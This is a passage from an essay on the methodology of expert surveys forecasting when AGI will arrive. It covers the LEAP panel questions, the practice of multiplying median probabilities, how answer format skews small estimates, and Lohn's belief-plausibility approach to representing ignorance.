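When a survey's date changes from one round to the next, the respondents may have changed their minds or different people may have replied. Surveying the same people again helps separate these two explanations. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted researchers who had answered the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, and also recruited new ones. Their survey's 50% date for human-level AI was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a pattern in which forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. Between these two surveys, however, the date barely changed, so the distance fell from 45 years to 41.

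LEAP can follow changes much more closely, since it surveys the same people about once a month and plans to repeat some questions every year. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about where AI would fall by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A change in who answered can't explain these increases. But the comparison wouldn't reveal the effect of difficulty imagining certain futures if it influenced both sets of answers equally.

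In LEAP's AGI question, unlike in the ESPAI questions, panellists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and then gave dates assuming it would. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive could therefore express this before naming a year. Multiplying the probabilities attached to the median expert's dates by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 gives the overall probabilities.

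| Most panellists agree that AGI exists | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median falls after 2050, at about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the second and third rows. The probability of a late date is between 20% and 40%, or about 34% on a straight line between 2065 and 2100. In ESPAI, it was only about 10% based on the fixed-probabilities answers and about 42% based on the fixed-years answers. LEAP panelists don't appear to ignore late arrival, although a probability of about a third could still be too low or too high.

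These products are approximate because multiplying a group's medians can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three experts put the probability of arrival before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the probability of arrival by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 70%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 66.5%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid the approximation by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

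Separating "whether" from "when" has a drawback too, because the question about 2100 suggests two options. If this pulls answers 30% of the way towards equal shares, as in the earlier examples, a stated 80% would correspond to a belief of about 93%. Most of the remaining 20% might then come from the form of the question rather than from a serious expectation that AGI won't arrive by 2100. LEAP could check this by asking some panellists to divide 100% among several periods and "never".

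The definition of AGI adds uncertainty. In the main text of the institute's summary, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and is allowed to cost up to five times as much as a person. A footnote instead describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder. The forecast is also for when a majority of panellists agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does.

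LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, and its scoring rules give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. But few panellists can expect to collect a reward for a question about 2050 or 2100. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether people who do well on near-term questions hold different long-term views. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent a median of 90. Taking this much time may reduce errors from haste.

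### Percentages, odds and degrees of ignorance

Even a careful question can produce misleading estimates if the answer format influences people. In the extinction survey that Bouchard cited, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the same sample of college graduates completed "1 in X" in a follow-up instead of giving a percentage. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

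The follow-up asked for odds and also showed people ten example probabilities, including a coin toss, death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The examples may have taught people what small probabilities mean, or may have suggested that a very small probability was expected. Percentages could instead bias estimates upward, since people may rarely think of numbers below 1%. A test with four groups, using each format with and without the examples, could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

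The effect on AGI dates would probably be smaller, because most of the probabilities are far from zero and many AI researchers have a date in mind. It could matter for outcomes people consider very unlikely. The median ESPAI respondent gave full automation of labor within ten years a 0% chance, which could mean anything from 1 in 200 to 1 in a billion. Forecasters who saw the odds of death by lightning just before estimating the chance that AGI never arrives might give a much lower estimate.

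A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: evidence for an event, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one star is certain. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

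Lohn writes about AI catastrophes, but the method could help to identify neglected late dates. By his formula, probability is the evidence for an event divided by the evidence for and against it. Two invented forecasters could both give AGI an 80% chance by 2075:

| | Evidence for arrival by 2075 | Evidence for a later date or never | Ignorance | Plausibility of a later date or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
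| Forecaster A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An ordinary survey would record the same 20% probability of late arrival from forecasters A and B. A has reasons to think late arrival improbable, while B knows little either way, perhaps because she can't picture the methods people might invent after 2050. Lohn's extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, would show this difference. But they wouldn't give B the evidence she lacks, and people can misjudge their own ignorance, as the mechanics did when they hardly noticed that anything was missing from the shortened fault trees.

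Combining several experts' estimates is also harder than averaging probabilities. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to an event. If they assign the rest to the event not happening, one of the standard rules gives a combined belief and plausibility of 4.2%. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead have no evidence against the event and leave the rest unassigned, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%.

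Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that these measures may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. The experiments on lower and upper probabilities also showed that giving a range doesn't remove partition dependence.
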